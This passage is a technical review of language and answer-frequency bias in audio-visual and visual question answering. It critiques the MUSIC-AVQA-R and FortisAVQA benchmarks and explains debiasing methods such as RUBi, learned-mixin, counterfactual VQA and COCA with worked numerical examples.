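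A model that relies on answer frequencies can still do well on a test split with new combinations. Agrawal and colleagues noted this problem in C-VQA, an earlier split of the VQA data with new combinations, where answer frequencies were nearly the same in training and testing. In *AGQA 2.0*, Grunde-McLaughlin (2022) reported remaining biases in several AGQA categories and balanced the answers more strictly, which reduced the balanced set from 3.9 million questions to 2.27 million.

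A test can reword a question without changing the video, the right answer or the answer frequencies. For example, Xiao and colleagues rephrased a question about how a man reacts after a certain action so that it described the action first and then asked what he does next. Video-language models were surprisingly sensitive to such changes, especially when they had no answer options. A model that scores lower after rephrasing might have tied its answers to particular phrases, or it might have misunderstood the new sentence. MUSIC-AVQA-R, a test set for questions about music videos, combines rephrased questions with a split into frequent and rare answers.

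## Frequent and rare answers in audio-visual question answering

A model can answer more than half the questions in MUSIC-AVQA correctly from the question alone. STG, the network that Li and colleagues published with the dataset, scores 71.52% with all its inputs and, as Ma and colleagues point out, 54.09% with only the question. With only the question, STG keeps 75% of its lead over guessing if chance is 1 in 42, but 58% if informed guessing would score, for example, 30%.

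Ma and colleagues built MUSIC-AVQA-R to test how much models depend on such regularities. They reworded every test question and scored frequent answers (the head) and rare answers (the tail) separately. They kept the skewed training questions, whereas MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 added questions to even out the answers.

### Rewording the questions

Ma and colleagues used QuillBot, an online paraphrasing tool, to reword each of the 9,129 test questions 25 times. Three students voted on each of the 228,225 rewordings, and those approved by at least two went into the dataset. That left 211,572 rewordings, about 23 per original question, with the same videos and answers. The vocabulary grew from 93 words to 465.

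They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.839 for the votes and conclude that the rewordings are of very high quality. Kappa measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. But 0.84 is what their vote counts give for plain agreement, the share of pairs of votes that match. The students approved 87% of the time, so two of them would agree on 77% of rewordings by chance. Kappa is then

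(0.84 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.30

which is much less impressive, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all votes go the same way.

Some accepted rewordings also change the question's meaning. One original question asks which instrument sounds at the same time as the pipa, a Chinese lute. Several of its rewordings ask which piece of music is playing, but none of the 42 possible answers is a piece of music.

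### Dividing the answers into head and tail

Ma and colleagues sorted the questions into nine groups by whether they concern sound, picture or both, and by whether they ask about existence, location, number, comparison or timing. They then applied GQA-OOD's rules with the same limits, 0.9 for a group's normalised entropy and 1.2 times the average count for a tail answer.

Take a group of 100 questions with four answers, which occur 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. Its normalised entropy is

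ē = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.05 ln 0.05) / ln 4 = 0.75

so the group stays. The average answer occurs 25 times and the threshold is 30, which puts the first answer in the head and the other three in the tail.

This rule fails when answers are about equally common. If 55 answers are "yes" and 45 are "no", the threshold is 60 and both answers land in the tail. The original paper got round this by always putting the commoner of two answers in the head. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FortisAVQA and MAVEN*, replaced the fixed multiplier with a rule that adapts to each group. FortisAVQA has the same number of reworded questions as MUSIC-AVQA-R, but its head consists of the ⌊kN⌋ commonest of a group's N answers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and k is the smallest number for which

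share of questions covered by the head ≥ 1 − k

In the example, N is 4, so k must be at least 0.25 for the head to contain any answer. At k = 0.25, the head would have to cover 75% of the questions, but the first answer covers only 60%. The required coverage falls as k rises, and the first answer meets it at k = 0.4, so the head is the same as before. With two answers, k is 0.5 and the head is the more common answer, so the rule needs no exception for this case.

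Moving the boundary between head and tail answers can change a tail score a lot. FCNLSTM, an older network that receives the sound but not the picture, probably gave the same answers in both papers, because its overall score is almost the same and its head and tail scores are identical in four of the nine groups. Yet its tail accuracy on counting questions about the picture went from 5.3% to 35.0%. Tail scores from the two papers therefore can't safely be compared, except in groups where the boundary didn't move.

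The entropy filter doesn't seem to have removed anything from FortisAVQA, since the 142,548 head questions and 69,024 tail questions add up to all 211,572. A yes/no group has entropy below 0.9 only if one answer accounts for more than about 68% of its questions. The existence questions split 53:47 and the audio-visual comparisons 51:49, so the filter should have removed both groups. With answers this evenly split, the labels "frequent" and "rare" make little sense.

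The groups are also much broader than those in GQA-OOD, which combine a type of question with the thing it asks about. Broad groups can hide some shortcuts. For example, the answer to the existence question "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?" is "yes" 90% of the time. The existence group as a whole is split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so other templates in it must lean towards "no".

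Suppose a group has two templates with 100 questions each. The first has 90 "yes" answers and 10 "no", and the second has 20 "yes" and 80 "no". The 110 "yes" questions are the head, and the 90 "no" questions are the tail. A model that always says "yes" to the first template and "no" to the second gets 90 head questions right (82%) and 80 tail questions right (89%). It does better on the tail than on the head, even though it ignores the video and answers every question with a shortcut.

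### What rewording does to the scores

Ma and colleagues tested 13 existing systems on the reworded questions. These are some of the overall scores:

| System | Input besides the question | Original wording | Reworded | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNLSTM | sound | 60.3% | 54.1% | 6.2 |
| MCAN | picture | 65.5% | 57.3% | 8.2 |
| LAViT | both | 68.9% | 47.4% | 21.5 |
| STG | both | 71.52% | 52.80% | 18.7 |
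| LAVisH | both | 73.76% | 57.63% | 16.1 |

LAVisH lost 16 points again when the same group retested it for FortisAVQA.

Rare answers are unlikely to explain these drops, because the overall score includes every answer, frequent or rare. Li and colleagues split their questions into training and test sets at random, so answers should be about equally common in both, and rewording a question doesn't change its answer. More rewordings survived for some types of question than for others, but this had little effect. Weighting STG's original scores for the nine types by the new mix gives an average of 71.8%, so nearly all of its 18.7-point drop must come from the wording.

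Ma and colleagues suspect that the models tied their answers to particular words, but the models may also have failed to understand the new questions. At least 372 of the 465 words don't occur in the original dataset, so a network that learns words only from the training questions has had no training on them. STG with video, sound and a reworded question does slightly worse than STG with only the original question. It also does worse than FCNLSTM, which doesn't take video as input.

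If poor English were the whole explanation, FCNLSTM's score should have dropped as much, since that model also uses an LSTM to process the question. Its score may have had less room to fall, because a model can get about 54% from the question alone. Head and tail scores on the original wording would help by showing the effect of answer frequency without unfamiliar words. It would also help to know how often a model changes its answer between two faithful rewordings of the same question.

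### Why tail accuracy can be higher than head accuracy

The scores by question type look odd at first, because the tail often comes out ahead:

| Question | STG head | STG tail | LAVisH head | LAVisH tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, number | 56.4% | 41.5% | 61.7% | 44.0% |
| Sound, comparison | 62.3% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 60.4% |
| Picture, number | 59.9% | 12.9% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Picture, location | 64.3% | 54.0% | 70.2% | 64.7% |
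| Both, existence | 73.4% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| Both, location | 35.4% | 40.5% | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| Both, number | 48.3% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 14.9% |
| Both, comparison | 53.3% | 62.4% | 59.3% | 65.1% |
| Both, timing | 40.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 46.3% |

Existence and comparison questions have two answers, so a preference for one raises accuracy on it and lowers accuracy on the other. Suppose a model works out the answer to a share g of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing the head answer with probability b. Then

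head accuracy = g + (1 − g)b

tail accuracy = g + (1 − g)(1 − b)

The two accuracies add up to 1 + g, whatever b is. Their average therefore depends only on how often the model can answer without guessing, and it is 50% when the model always guesses. The gap between them mostly reflects which answer the model gives more often when guessing.

A single score can be misleading. BiLSTM Attn, another older network, gets 74.4% on the tail of the audio-visual comparisons, well above STG, but only 27.6% on the head. Its average is 51.0%, so it was more or less guessing, and usually guessed the tail answer. STG averages 57.9% on these questions, which is what a model would get by working out about 16% of them and guessing the rest. Averaging still doesn't expose a model that guesses by template, as in the example with two templates, because such a model scores well on both answers.

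The low accuracy on rare answers to counting questions is better evidence of a problem. These questions have many possible answers, so a model that avoids the rare ones gains little accuracy on any other single answer. When counting from the picture, or from picture and sound, STG and LAVisH get roughly half to two thirds of the frequent answers right but only 8% to 15% of the rare ones. BiLSTM Attn gets none of the rare answers right when counting from the picture. We would expect this from models that have learned to answer "one" or "two", though larger groups of instruments are also harder to count.

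### Many rewordings, far fewer questions

Ma and colleagues criticise GQA-OOD for having only 2,796 test questions and present the size of their own test, 211,572 questions, as an advantage. But 23 rewordings of one question share a video and an answer, and a model that can't find the clarinet in one version probably can't in the others. If all the questions were independent, a score near 60% would have a margin of error of 0.2 points. If a model always treated the rewordings of a question alike, the margin would be 1 point, the same as for 9,129 independent questions. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and questions about the same video aren't independent either.

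This matters more for small groups. FortisAVQA's tail for audio-visual counting has 3,906 questions, but they come from only about 186 originals. A score near 10% could then be off by about 4 points, rather than the 1 point expected if all 3,906 questions were independent.

To save money, Ma and colleagues tested large models on a 1% sample of FortisAVQA, which has 2,123 questions. The smallest group in the sample, again the rare-answer (tail) questions on audio-visual counting, has only 41 questions. GPT-4o answered 16 of them correctly and Qwen2.5-VL answered 25, so their published scores of 39.02% and 60.98% each have a margin of error of about 15 points.

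### Large models that may not have heard the music

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which were not trained on MUSIC-AVQA, scored 54.1% and 50.1% on samples of the original questions, and 56.1% and 57.1% on the FortisAVQA sample. Ma and colleagues take the lack of any drop as a sign that large models are more robust. But these models never learned the original templates, so they had no advantage from them to lose when the questions were reworded.

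GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL also probably didn't receive the soundtrack. The survey by You and colleagues lists Qwen2.5-VL as having no audio encoder. GPT-4o has one, but Ma and colleagues describe it as a model that takes images and text, so they probably gave it only frames. When asked to count instruments it couldn't hear, Qwen2.5-VL still got 88.1% of the head answers right, presumably by counting the visible ones. On audio-visual comparisons, GPT-4o got 13.7% on the head and 63.2% on the tail. The average of 38.4% is below the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses, which suggests that some of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no".

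Qwen2.5-Omni-7B accepts sound, so it gives a fairer idea of what a model can do without training on the dataset. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) reports 64.5% for it on the 9,129 original questions. Dehdashti got 56.8% from it on a subset of 7,402, but used spoken questions and required a strict match to the list of answers, either of which could have lowered the score.

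### Q-TriM

Kim and Baek (2026), in *Q-TriM*, report 70.89% on MUSIC-AVQA-R, 18 points above STG. Q-TriM is a classifier trained on MUSIC-AVQA, with no component designed to remove bias. What is new is mainly how it combines its inputs. It cuts the video into two-second segments, each with a picture vector v and a sound vector a, and represents the question by a vector t. One of its steps, which Kim and Baek call tri-modal attention, weights each segment i by how well its sound matches the question and then adds up the pictures:

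wᵢ = exp(aᵢ · t) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ · t)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

For a question about which instrument plays first, the sound can indicate which moments to look at. The network also uses the picture to find which moments to listen to. It adds two ordinary attention steps, one using only the sound and one using only the picture, and weights the four results according to the question.

Removing tri-modal attention lowers Q-TriM's score to 68.92%. Removing all three new components lowers it to 66.96%, practically the same as the 66.95% of MCCD, the debiasing method that Ma and colleagues published with the benchmark. Much of Q-TriM's lead over older networks therefore probably comes from its pretrained encoders, including CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on far more English than 33 templates contain. Rewording the questions lowers Q-TriM's score by 6.8 points and STG's by 18.7.

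It scores 70.89% on MUSIC-AVQA-R, 2.9 points above the previous best network, QA-TIGER (67.99%). On the original test its lead is only 0.06 points, or about five questions, which is smaller than the 0.10-point difference that *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reports from running QA-TIGER again. Kim and Baek also used MUSIC-AVQA-R itself to compare five settings for how many image patches to keep, and reported the best result. This can't account for the lead over QA-TIGER, because even the worst setting scored 70.11%.

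Q-TriM is much better than STG at counting, with a tail accuracy of 57.9% for counting from the picture and 44.2% for counting from picture and sound. It is hardly better on comparisons. Averaged over head and tail, its accuracy is 59.0% on audio-visual comparisons, against 57.9% for STG, and 59.4% on comparisons of sounds, against 59.9% for STG. A network can therefore get a higher overall score on MUSIC-AVQA-R while still being close to guessing on one kind of question.

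### Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B

Dehdashti's Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B has no such weak spot. On random samples of 3,000 head and 3,000 tail questions from MUSIC-AVQA-R, it scores 96.5% and 95.6%. Some of the results by question type:

| Question | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, comparison | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| Picture, number | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Both, existence | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Both, number | 99.7% | 97.4% |
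| Both, comparison | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| Both, timing | 87.3% | 91.7% |

Head and tail refer to frequent and rare answers, as *AV-Master* (2025) explains, not to frequent and rare phrasings, as Dehdashti describes them. The gap of 0.9 points therefore shows that the model's accuracy depends little on how common an answer is. Rewording also has little effect, since both scores differ by only about a point from the 97.3% that the same model gets on the original wording.

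These results rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to always give a frequent answer. A model that did this would get nothing right in the tail, but this one gets over 97% of the rare numbers right. It also seems to need a detailed record of the music. A version with 32 tokens that each describe about a second of sound scored 95.9% on the original wording, while a version with 32 tokens made from one summary of the whole track scored 69.9%, although the two also used different audio encoders.

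About a fifth of the videos were no longer available. Only 247 of the 594 questions that compare sounds remained (42%), compared with 81% of all test questions. But the missing questions can't explain the model's lead over Q-TriM. The model got about 7,200 of the 7,402 remaining original questions right, so even if it had got every missing question wrong, it would have scored 78.9% on the full test, above Q-TriM's 77.7%.

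Accuracy varied more between training runs. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1% on the original wording. The differences came mainly from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%. Dehdashti tested only the first run on MUSIC-AVQA-R, so another run might score several points higher or lower there.

There was no question-only run, which would have been the direct way to measure the language prior. Dehdashti instead removed inputs from the trained model in two other ways:

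| Input | All questions | Audio-visual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Frames and question, no music | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Frames only, no music or question | 53.7% | 80.3% |

The last figure is strange because the model got 80.3% of these comparisons right without being given the question, which might be whether the instrument on the right is more rhythmic than the one on the left. Dehdashti suggests that the model relied on frequent answers or visual cues. Frequent answers alone can't explain the score, since the more common answer accounts for only about 51% of these comparisons in the full test set. Even if every missing question had the other answer, the more common one would account for about 57% of the remaining 972.

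Something in the frames must therefore help the model predict the answer without seeing the question. The model may have learned which kinds of instrument are usually the correct answer in such comparisons. It may also have recognised a video from training and repeated an answer it had learned for that video. Rewording the questions and separating rare answers from frequent ones would expose neither shortcut, because the videos stay the same. Testing the model on videos that weren't in its training set would at least show how much it gains from recognising training videos.

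## Debiasing with a second model that learns the bias

A model learns the link between a question's wording and its usual answer because that link lowers its loss. Several debiasing methods train a second model, called the bias model, to learn this link. The bias model receives only the question, or part of it, so it can predict the answer only from the wording. During training, its predictions change the main model's loss so that the main model gains little from learning the same link. Researchers then usually discard the bias model and test the main model alone. They could also build a bias model that receives only the image, but according to the survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), models rely on the question alone more often than on the image alone.

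The four best-known versions date from 2018 to 2020. They were designed for questions about photographs and for small networks that choose from a closed answer list, so they are now mostly of historical interest. But *Compressing And Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering* (2022) applied two of them, RUBi and LMH, to pretrained vision-language models, and Ma and colleagues' MCCD adapts the idea of a bias model to audio-visual questions. The oldest method, adversarial regularisation, is harder to apply to current language models because it needs a separate vector for the question, whereas a model such as Qwen2-VL processes the question and the frames in one sequence.

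### Making the question useless to a blind model

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set two networks against each other. The main model's question encoder turns the question into a vector, and a small network tries to predict the answer from that vector alone. The encoder has to help the main model answer correctly while making the small network fail. If L_main and L_blind are the losses of the two networks, the main model minimises

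L_main − λ · L_blind

while the small network minimises L_blind. In practice, the researchers reverse the sign of the small network's training signal when it reaches the encoder.

The number λ sets how hard the encoder works against the small network. If λ is too large, the encoder removes even the information that "What color...?" asks for a colour, and the main model can't answer either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a second goal, which is to make the answer more certain once the model has the image. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H, and trained the encoder to increase

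H(answer, given the question) − H(answer, given the question and image)

Only the encoder learns from this term, because the rest of the network could satisfy it simply by becoming overconfident.

On VQA-CP v2, a test split whose answer frequencies differ from those in training, the two terms together raised SAN's accuracy from 25.0% to 33.3%, but UpDown's only from 39.7% to 41.2%. UpDown's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 65.5% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1% to 35.5% on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. UpDown may have lost useful information about the question along with the bias.

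### Masking the main model's logits

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the bias model to change how much the main model learns from each example. A question-only branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer. These numbers form a mask, which multiplies the main model's logits:

masked logits = main logits ∘ σ(branch output)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends on the masked logits.

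Suppose most bananas in the training pictures are yellow. In Cadene and colleagues' illustration, the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a yellow banana. The mask raises this to 0.94, which cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the example changes the main model less. For a green banana, the mask lowers the probability of "green" from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the example changes the main model more.

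The branch also has its own loss for predicting the answer from the question. UpDown with RUBi scored 44.2% on VQA-CP v2 with this loss and 39.5% without it, which was no better than UpDown alone.

RUBi did better on S-MRL, a simpler network that Cadene and colleagues designed, raising its score from 38.5% to 47.1%. When they instead used no bias model and sampled the training questions so that all answers were equally common within each question type, S-MRL reached 42.1%, a gain about two fifths as large as RUBi's.

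### Multiplying the two predictions

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained the bias model first. For questions about images, it received only the question type, one of 65 labels such as "What color is". They then trained the main model by multiplying the two models' probabilities, answer by answer, and rescaling the results to add up to one:

p̂ ∝ p ∘ b

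Here p is the main model's prediction and b is the bias model's. The method is called a product of experts. The loss depends on the combined prediction p̂, but only the main model is trained on this loss.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the bias model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9. The gap between this and 1 sets the strength of the training signal, which is therefore 0.1. If the bias model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1, the signal is 0.9. Ordinary training, which doesn't use the bias model, gives a signal of 0.5 in both cases.

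For 100 questions with the same wording, 90 of which have the answer "yes", the signals add up as follows:

| Right answer | Questions | Ordinary signal, each | Ordinary signal, total | Product signal, each | Product signal, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 90 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.1 | 9 |
| no | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 9 |

In ordinary training, the "yes" questions outweigh the "no" questions by 40. With the product, each rare-answer question counts nine times as much as a common one, so the two totals cancel and the wording alone no longer pushes the main model towards "yes". But the total signal falls from 50 to 18, effectively reducing the amount of training data, which Clark and colleagues note as a possible drawback.

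In practice, the plain product hardly helped on VQA-CP v2, where it raised UpDown's score from 39.2% to 39.9%. A version called learned-mixin did much better, at 48.7%. It lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each example x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The weight g(x) is never negative. A weight of 1 gives the plain product, and 0 gives ordinary training. For "How many...?" questions, where the bias model favours "2", the weight was 5.61 for a picture of two animals and 0.17 for a picture of 17 birds.

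This method fails if training drives the weight to zero, because the main model then learns the bias itself. LMH, short for "learned-mixin +H", discourages this with a penalty proportional to the entropy of softmax(g(x) · log b), where g(x) is the weight and b is the bias model's prediction. The penalty is largest when the weighted bias prediction is spread evenly over the answers, as it is when the weight is zero. LMH raised the score to 52.1% and the weight for the 17 birds from 0.17 to 1.95.

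A weight that is too large can overcorrect. In the example with 100 questions, a weight of 2 turns the bias model's odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. The 90 "yes" questions then give a total signal of 1.1, against 9.9 from the 10 "no" questions, so the wording pushes the main model towards "no". This helps on VQA-CP, where answers that are rare in training become common in the test, but hurts on ordinary questions. Clark and colleagues chose the size of the penalty using the VQA-CP test questions, which they acknowledge as an important caveat.

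### Subtracting the direct effect of the question

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, kept the bias model at test time and subtracted its contribution. They started from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The question Q and the image V both have arrows to K, the knowledge that comes from combining them, and K has an arrow to the answer A. Q and V also have arrows straight to A:

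Q → K ← V

K → A, Q → A, V → A

The direct arrow from Q to A stands for the language prior. To remove its effect, Niu and colleagues calculate each answer's score Z twice, once with everything available and once with only the question. An asterisk means that an input is blocked:

total effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

direct effect of the question = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

total effect − direct effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*)

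The system picks the answer for which this last difference is largest, in other words the answer that gains most from the image.

Separate branches of the network produce scores for the question, the image and the combination. In the best-performing version, Z is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), and a learned constant c, the same for every answer, replaces the score of each blocked branch. Suppose the question branch gives "yellow" a score of 2 and "green" a score of 0 for a banana's colour. The banana in the picture is green, so the other two branches together give "yellow" 1 and "green" 2. With c at 0, the scores are:

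| Answer | Full score | Question-only score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | log σ(3) = −0.05 | log σ(2) = −0.13 | 0.08 |
| green | log σ(2) = −0.13 | log σ(0) = −0.69 | 0.57 |

"Yellow" has the higher full score, but "green", the correct answer, has the larger difference. This formula can overcorrect too. If the other branches gave both colours a score of 1, the picture would not favour either. The differences would still be 0.08 for "yellow" and 0.38 for "green", so the formula would pick "green" only because it is the less usual answer.

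Niu and colleagues argue that discarding the question branch also throws away useful context, such as that "What color...?" should be answered with a colour, and that subtraction keeps this context. With the same trained S-MRL network, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 was 48.3% when the branch was discarded and 55.1% with subtraction. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose most, from 74.6% to 90.6%. Subtraction also raised RUBi's accuracy from 47.1% to 54.7%.

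### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Niu and colleagues list scores for all four methods on VQA-CP v2 and on VQA v2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing:

| Method | Network | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 | Change on VQA v2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | UpDown | 39.74% | 63.48% | |
| Adversarial regularisation | UpDown | 41.17% | 62.75% | −0.73 |
| Learned-mixin | UpDown | 48.78% | 63.26% | −0.22 |
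| LMH | UpDown | 52.01% | 56.35% | −7.13 |
| Counterfactual VQA | UpDown | 53.55% | 63.54% | +0.06 |
| None | S-MRL | 38.46% | 63.10% | |
| RUBi | S-MRL | 47.11% | 61.16% | −1.94 |
| Counterfactual VQA | S-MRL | 55.05% | 60.94% | −2.16 |

LMH loses by far the most accuracy on VQA v2 in exchange for its gain, but the size of the loss is uncertain. *Visual Perturbation-aware Collaborative Learning for Overcoming the Language Prior Problem* (Han, Nie and Yin, 2022) reports a loss of 7.02 points, although the scores in its own table differ by 7.13. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists LMH at 61.64%, which would be a loss of only 1.84 points. Different training settings could explain why the two papers disagree.

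Some loss is to be expected even from a method that works perfectly. Recall the dogs that are white 70% of the time in training and 30% of the time in the shifted test, and a model that recognises the colour in half the pictures. Its scores depend on what it does with the other half:

| Answer when the model can't recognise the colour | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Always "white", the common training answer | 85% | 65% |
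| "White" or "red" with equal probability | 75% | 75% |
| Always "red", the rare training answer | 65% | 85% |

Removing the prior lowers this model's score on the ordinary test by 10 points. Reversing it lowers that score by 20 points but gives the best score on the shifted test, even though the model recognises no more dogs than before.

Counterfactual VQA appears to reverse the language prior to some extent. *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021) held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions to test networks on questions like those they had trained on. With S-MRL, counterfactual VQA got 66.2% of the yes/no questions right in this set and 90.6% in the shifted test. A model that had merely stopped using the prior should score about the same on both. For LMH, the scores were 67.2% and 72.6%. The losses on VQA v2 don't show the reversal well, because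 each VQA v2 score comes from a network retrained on data with a weaker language prior.

### Trying to keep both scores

Niu and Zhang's introspective distillation aims to restore ordinary accuracy without losing the gains on the shifted test. It starts with a trained system that can make two predictions, an ordinary one that includes the language prior and a debiased one. A new network, the student, then learns from a mixture of the correct label and the debiased prediction:

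target = w · correct label + (1 − w) · debiased prediction

w = ordinary loss / (ordinary loss + debiased loss)

The two losses measure how badly each prediction did on the training example. For example, the debiased prediction might give the right answer a probability of 0.5. If the ordinary prediction gives it 0.9, the prior probably helped, w is 0.13, and the student's target for the right answer is 0.57. If the ordinary prediction gives it only 0.1, w is 0.77 and the target rises to 0.88. The student therefore learns to be more confident in the right answer when the prior is wrong than when it is right. If the debiased prediction overcorrects and does worse than the ordinary one, the target still includes some of the correct label.

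With LMH as the starting model, this raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 56.35% to 62.05% and lowered it on VQA-CP v2 by 0.70 points. With counterfactual VQA using S-MRL, it raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 60.94% to 63.40%, slightly above plain S-MRL, and left accuracy on VQA-CP v2 almost unchanged at 55.17%. A student that learned only from LMH's debiased predictions reached 59.09% on VQA v2, so nearly half of the improvement for LMH doesn't depend on the mixture. Averaging LMH's ordinary and debiased predictions with fixed weights didn't work as well. Giving the ordinary prediction a weight of only 10% lowered accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.01% to 47.35%.

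Niu and Zhang say the main limitation of their method is that the student still depends on the system it learns from. Weak debiased predictions from that system limit the student's score on the shifted test.

Other researchers tried to avoid losing accuracy on the ordinary test by changing what the main model learns from common answers. *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) shows LMH giving an uncommon answer when the common one was right. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples, to make better use of questions whose common answer is right. Wu and colleagues used no bias model and trained UpDown to give an answer a higher probability for the example it belongs to than for others with the same question type but a different answer. It scored 61.13% on VQA-CP v2 and 63.53% on VQA v2, so a model can gain a lot on the shifted test without losing much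 on the ordinary one. More recently, *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) replaces hard labels with the softer predictions of another model.

### When the bias model learns the wrong thing

All these methods assume that the bias model captures only spurious links, which hold in the training data but not where people will use the system. The assumption fails if the prior holds in both. In the violin questions, for example, the answer is "yes" 80% of the time. If that share also holds in use, and a clip contains weak evidence that is twice as likely when the violin is silent, the odds of "yes" fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so "yes" is still the better answer. But the main model has learned to leave the prior to the bias model, which is discarded, so it uses only the evidence and answers "no".

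When the link really is spurious, a model can stop relying on it and lose very little accuracy. Niu and Zhang trained BERT, a language model, to find answers in written passages, using only training passages with the answer in the first sentence. On passages with the answer elsewhere, it answered 11.0% of questions exactly right. Learned-mixin, with a bias model for the answer's position, raised this to 71.3% and lowered accuracy on first-sentence answers by only 0.7 points. The model can ignore position with little loss because the text contains everything needed to find the answer.

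A bias model can also cause trouble when its reliability depends on information it doesn't receive. The product of experts assumes that, once the right answer is known, the bias gives no further information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in a three-label task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They added a symbol to the start of a sentence. In four fifths of the examples the symbol matched the right label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A second symbol, at the end, showed which group the example belonged to, but the bias model received only the first symbol.

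With the plain product, the main model learned to use the second symbol to tell when the bias model was unreliable. To cancel the error, it lowered the score of the label that the bias model favoured, and it kept doing this after the researchers removed the bias model. On examples with a random first symbol, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that the symbol indicated, while an unbiased model would assign about 33%. Learned-mixin could instead turn the bias model off for those examples, and it assigned the label 34.5%.

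A bias model can also capture too little. LMH's bias model receives only the question type, but *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) found that the rest of the question contributes even more to language bias. Si and colleagues tried a version of LMH whose bias model covers more of the language input. On average across their nine shifted test sets, it scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary LMH but still slightly below plain UpDown. It also scored 7.1 points higher than ordinary LMH in-distribution, but 4.9 points lower on VQA-CP v2, whose construction closely matches a bias model that receives only the question type.

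## Debiasing audio-visual models

A bias model that receives only the question can't capture shortcuts that rely on the picture or the sound. For example, a model might answer "piano" whenever the soundtrack contains a piano, or "two" whenever the picture shows two players, regardless of the question. In a task with a question and an image, a model can take a shortcut from either one alone. Adding a soundtrack raises the number of incomplete sets of inputs it can exploit to six (each input alone and each pair).

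Two inputs together can also carry a bias that neither carries alone. *COCA* (Lao, Pu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of questions about where the first sound comes from. Suppose the answer is "left" for half of 100 such questions and "right" for the other half, so the wording alone doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose also that 50 of the clips show a piano, and that the answer is "left" in 40 of those and "right" in 40 of the other 50. A model that only checks for a piano then scores 80% without using the sound.

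A model that uses the question and only the sound or only the picture isn't always taking a shortcut, though, because some questions need only one of the two. In MUSIC-AVQA, 1,611 of the 9,129 test questions concern only the sound and 2,422 only the picture, together 44% of the total.

### COCA

Lao and colleagues retrained STG, the network published with MUSIC-AVQA, without the picture and then without the sound. Neither change lowered its accuracy much, which suggested that it wasn't combining the two. Their training method, COCA, starts from a causal graph:

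V → F ← Q

A → S ← Q

Q, F, S → K → G

The question Q determines which frames F matter in the video V and which sounds S matter in the audio A. The question, frames and sounds combine into joint knowledge K, which leads to the answer G. A shortcut goes directly from Q, F or S to G, bypassing K. Because Q helps to select F and S, a shortcut from F depends on both Q and V, and one from S on both Q and A.

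COCA adds two terms to the loss for each shortcut. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. For the question shortcut, COCA keeps the question but replaces the picture and sound with unrelated ones. A counterfactual term then trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all the answers:

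L_cf = KL(prediction from the wrong picture and sound ‖ even spread)

A factual term is meant to prevent overcorrection. It adds extra frames and sounds before and after the right clip, and trains the network not to change its prediction:

L_f = KL(prediction from the extended clip ‖ original prediction)

For the picture shortcut, the network uses the intact question to select frames, but everywhere else it gets a version with half the words replaced by words from another question. The sound shortcut is handled the same way. Here the factual term uses the question with a harmless phrase added, such as "in the video".

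COCA also adjusts how much training concentrates on each of the three shortcuts for each training question. The weight on each counterfactual term is the amount by which that prediction's entropy falls below the maximum, divided by the sum of these shortfalls for the three shortcuts. If the shortfalls are 2.0 for the question, 1.2 for the picture and 0.8 for the sound, the counterfactual terms get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each factual term gets one minus the matching counterfactual weight, which gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8.

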